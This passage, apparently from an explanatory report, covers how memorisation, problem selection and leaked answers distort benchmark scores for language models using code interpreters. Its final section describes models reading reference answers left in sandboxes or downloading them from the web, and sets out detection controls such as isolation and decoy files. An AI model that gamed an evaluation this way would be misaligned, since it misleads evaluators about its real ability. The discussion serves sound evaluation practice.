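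A model can sometimes complete a problem it has never seen if the ending is predictable. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this happens by running the test on seven open models with the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. No model completed any problem exactly when given 60% of it. When given 80%, the models completed 8.6%, because many AIME problems end in a stock request such as "Find m+n". The 54.6% for MATH-500 comes from the 60% test, so guessable endings probably explain at most a small part of it.

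A low score on the completion test is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the problems. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet in Anand's test the new model completed only 2.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model continues a text fragment without erasing what it had learned. Anand also searched the public training data of another model, OLMo 2, for a 15-word passage from the middle of each MATH-500 problem, and found it for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough to check.

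These tests did not include an interpreter, so they don't show how much contamination has changed any published gain from using one. They do give a reason to trust AIME 2025 more than AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5 models. Before ReTool's training, its Qwen2.5 model scored more than twice as high on AIME 2024 as on AIME 2025. Memorization could explain some of that difference, although the 2025 contest may also have been harder.

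### Fresh, private and generated problems

The best way to control for remembered answers is to test a model on problems written after its training ended. This limits the sample size, since AIME supplies only 30 problems a year, and those are fresh only for models trained before the contest. Even a new contest can overlap with old material. Anand notes that MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, found that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest.

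A private test stays useful for longer because its owner never publishes the questions. But outsiders can't check the reference answers or study the errors. Testing a company's model through its online service also sends that company the questions.

A program can also generate as many new problems as an evaluator wants. Wu and colleagues wrote one that produces random arithmetic, such as

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

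which equals about 8586.0004. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell steadily as the expressions grew longer, with no sign of remembered answers. For a tool comparison, though, these problems are too one-sided. One line of Python solves any of them, so the gain would be free of contamination but would measure only arithmetic.

Wu and colleagues used the generated problems to study a different effect of contamination. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards noticeably raised its MATH-500 score, even though such rewards carry no information about which answers are right. On the generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards reliably improved the model's performance, but random rewards did not. They conclude that the training had helped the model retrieve what it remembered. They also report that part of the rise came from the model adapting to the test's chat format, in which it had done badly before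 training. A higher MATH-500 score therefore doesn't prove that a Qwen2.5 model trained to use Python has become better at mathematics.

### The same problem with new numbers

Another control keeps a problem's structure and changes its numbers. For *UGMathBench*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 5,062 undergraduate problems from their university's homework system, which gives students different numbers to prevent copying. One problem asks for the integral of x²ᵃ⁻¹ cos(xᵃ), where a is a whole number from 2 to 10. The answer is (xᵃ sin(xᵃ) + cos(xᵃ))/a plus a constant. A model that remembered only the answer for a = 3 would fail when a = 5.

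Each problem has three versions. Average accuracy counts every version separately, while effective accuracy is the share of problems that a model solves in all three. The table gives both for OpenAI's o1-mini, the best of the 23 models tested. None of the models had an interpreter.

| Problems | Number | Average accuracy (%) | Solved in every version (%) | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All subjects | 5,062 | 68.0 | 56.3 | 11.7 |
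| Linear algebra | 498 | 75.2 | 65.9 | 9.4 |
| Number theory | 46 | 76.8 | 58.7 | 18.1 |

The number-theory gap looks large, but 58.7% is only 27 problems out of 46, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

A gap also doesn't prove that a model remembered anything. Suppose a model understands every problem but has a 10% chance of making a calculation error on each version. It would average 90% but solve all three versions of only 0.9³, or 73%, of the problems. This case is realistic because calculation errors were the most common type when Xu and colleagues classified o1-mini's mistakes.

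They also leaked problems on purpose, by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on general mathematics data mixed with part of one version of the test. As the leaked share rose from 5% to 20%, the gap grew from 3.43 to 4.64 points. An increase was expected, but all 23 models in the main results have gaps of at least 3.8 points, so 4.64 wouldn't stand out. A higher score on one version than on the others would be a clearer sign of a leak. O1-mini scored between 67.9% and 68.1% on each of the three versions, so it probably hadn't seen one more than the others.

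Effective accuracy, like MathBench's circular evaluation, magnifies small improvements in consistency. If Python cuts the chance of a slip from 10% to 2%, average accuracy rises by 8 points, but effective accuracy, the share of problems solved in every version, rises by 21 points, from 73% to 94%. Anyone reporting a tool gain on such a benchmark needs to state which measure they used.

Changing the numbers in a problem prevents a model from reusing a memorised answer but not a memorised method, and this can favour the run with Python. If the necklace problem is changed to use 15 beads, the memorised answer of 88 no longer helps, but a model that has memorised the enumeration program only needs to change `n = 16` to `n = 15`. The altered test could therefore show a larger gain from Python than the original, largely because of memorised code rather than reasoning.

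The homework system already had a program for each problem. For a competition problem, someone has to find new numbers that still give a sensible answer, work out that answer, and check that the difficulty hasn't changed much.

### Familiar tables in data analysis

Memory matters differently in notebook tasks, where a model may have seen the dataset in training. GPT-4 kept choosing the Titanic and Iris datasets when it wrote tasks for CIBench. Even the prompts that Zhang and colleagues gave it had sample instructions that match the Titanic table's columns, such as removing a `Cabin` column and turning `Sex` into 0 and 1. Most `Cabin` entries in that table are missing, a fact that a model can learn from the many Titanic notebooks in its training data. It can then write suitable code without first inspecting the data, which an analyst would have to do with an unfamiliar file.

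CIBench always provides an interpreter, so it doesn't measure how much having one improves scores. Familiar data can still distort its comparisons between models, and it makes the scores a poor guide to performance on new data.

In 2024, the recent datasets that Zhang and colleagues added to their templates helped reduce the risk that models had already seen the data. Those datasets are now at least two years old and the benchmark is public, so newer models may have trained on both. The templates also supply only about half of the questions.

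Replacing the data while keeping the questions stops a model from using remembered results, such as the penguins' mean flipper length, but leaves the sequence of steps and most of the code unchanged. Zhang and colleagues based their templates partly on the Python libraries' tutorials, so a model may only have to insert new column names into code it has seen many times. That is a fair test for someone who wants routine charts, but it doesn't test whether the model can plan an unfamiliar analysis.

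New data can also change how hard a question is. Suppose the replacement table marks missing measurements with 999 instead of leaving them blank. The instruction is still to drop incomplete rows, but the usual command, `dropna()`, now removes nothing. A lower score would then reflect messier data rather than the loss of a remembered answer.

An evaluator can separate the two by giving the model both the familiar table and an altered copy with the same size, column types and pattern of missing values, but new names and values. The evaluator then has to recompute and check every reference output for the copy, and the invented values may lack the oddities that make real data difficult.

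### Problems chosen because a model failed them

Some evaluators remove problems that a model can solve without a tool, since a tool can't improve on a correct answer. If they use the same run to choose the problems and to set the baseline, even a useless tool will appear to help.

Suppose a model always solves 600 of 1,000 problems, never solves another 200, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 200. In one run without a tool, it fails about 300: the 200 it never solves and about 100 of those it has a 50% chance of solving. The evaluator then retests the model on only those 300 problems, with a tool that does nothing. The model solves about half of the 100 this time, so its score on the 300 rises from 0% to about 16.7%.

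That apparent gain is regression to the mean, which probably also exaggerated the changes that Zeng and colleagues measured after sorting their GSM8K problems. A second run without the tool would also give about 16.7%, so measuring the baseline again after choosing the problems corrects for the effect and takes one more run.

A new baseline removes the false gain but doesn't make the chosen problems representative. Suppose Python lets the model solve 60 of the 200 impossible problems but makes it fail 60 others that it used to solve every time. Its score stays at 70% over all 1,000 problems but rises from 16.7% to 36.7% on the chosen 300, because the selection excluded the 60 problems it newly fails.

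Li and colleagues selected problems in this way for TIDE-Bench, but they did measure the baseline again. They ran Qwen3-4B without tools on each set and kept the 500 problems it did worst on. This left MATH-500 unchanged and removed only 25 of 525 Omni-MATH problems, but it cut GSM8K from 1,319 problems to 500. Qwen3-4B had solved 81% of GSM8K and failed about 250 problems, so it had already solved roughly half of the 500 they kept.

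On the reduced GSM8K set, Qwen3-4B scored 55% in the screening stage, 89.6% in the main test without tools and 86.8% with them. Li and colleagues used the main test without tools as the baseline, so they found a drop of 2.8 points with tools. Using the screening score instead would have made it seem that tools added almost 32 points.

Regression to the mean can't explain all of the rise from 55% to 89.6%. The model's MATH score also rose, from 49% to 93.8%, and nobody had removed any problems from that set. The listed token limit was lower for the main test than for the screening, so a change in how the researchers scored the answers is the more likely cause.

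The selection also puts Qwen3-4B at a disadvantage against the other models, because the remaining GSM8K problems are those that are hard for Qwen3-4B in particular. Screening with a model from outside the comparison would avoid this, although problems that are hard for that model may be easy for the models under test.

Choosing problems that suit a tool makes more sense for training. Cheng and colleagues kept training problems that a teacher model solved substantially more often with Python than without. A 4B student trained on these problems scored 75.0% with Python on HMMT 2025, compared with 69.6% for one trained on random problems. On BeyondAIME the advantage was only 1.2 points. They tested the students on benchmarks separate from the training problems, so the selection could not inflate those scores directly.

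The same filter would be a bad way to choose problems for a benchmark. If a teacher model has a 50% chance of solving a problem with or without Python, and attempts it four times each way, the Python attempts will be ahead by two or more correct answers 14% of the time by luck alone. A benchmark that kept such problems would show an advantage for Python that would disappear in a second run.

### Answers in the sandbox and on the internet

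A model can use remembered answers with or without a code interpreter, but it can open a file of answers only when it can run code. Answers leaked through the sandbox therefore add directly to the measured gain from the tool. If a model can solve 60 of 100 problems either way and finds the answers to 20 more in a file, its gain appears to be 20 points.

A model can come across leaked answers without searching for them. In a data-analysis task, listing the files in the folder is a sensible first step. If the evaluator copied the whole benchmark into the sandbox, the list may include the reference solutions. Files left over from another rollout can also expose answers if the evaluator doesn't reset the sandbox between rollouts.

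Internet access creates a similar leak, because a short program can download a public benchmark along with its answers. In TIDE-Bench, only the run with tools included web search, so a model could have looked up a MATH solution. The eight systems averaged 0.006 searches per MATH problem, or about 24 searches in 4,000 attempts. Even if every search had found an answer, the average score would have risen by only about 0.6 points.

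The best control is a sandbox that has no network connection and contains only the files the task needs, with the answers and the scoring program on a separate machine. Safety is another reason to disconnect the network. Anthropic reported in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026) that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

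If the sandbox is isolated, the evaluator has to install every library and dataset in advance. For example, the reference code for CIBench's penguin notebook loads the table with a Seaborn function that normally downloads it. Without a stored copy, this first step would fail, and so would every later chart.

Some tasks need the internet, and for those the evaluator has to inspect the rollouts. A program can search them for web addresses, directory listings and reads of unexpected files, and people can then check the suspicious cases and a random sample of the rest. The evaluator can also leave a decoy file of wrong answers in the sandbox and check whether any appear in the model's responses. The decoy could mislead a model that opened it in good faith, so it belongs in a separate run.

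Reading rollouts takes time and is much less useful for detecting memorized answers. After Qwen2.5-7B restored the question about 2²⁴, it wrote a complete and correct solution, but a reader can't tell from that solution whether the model computed the 7 or had memorized it.
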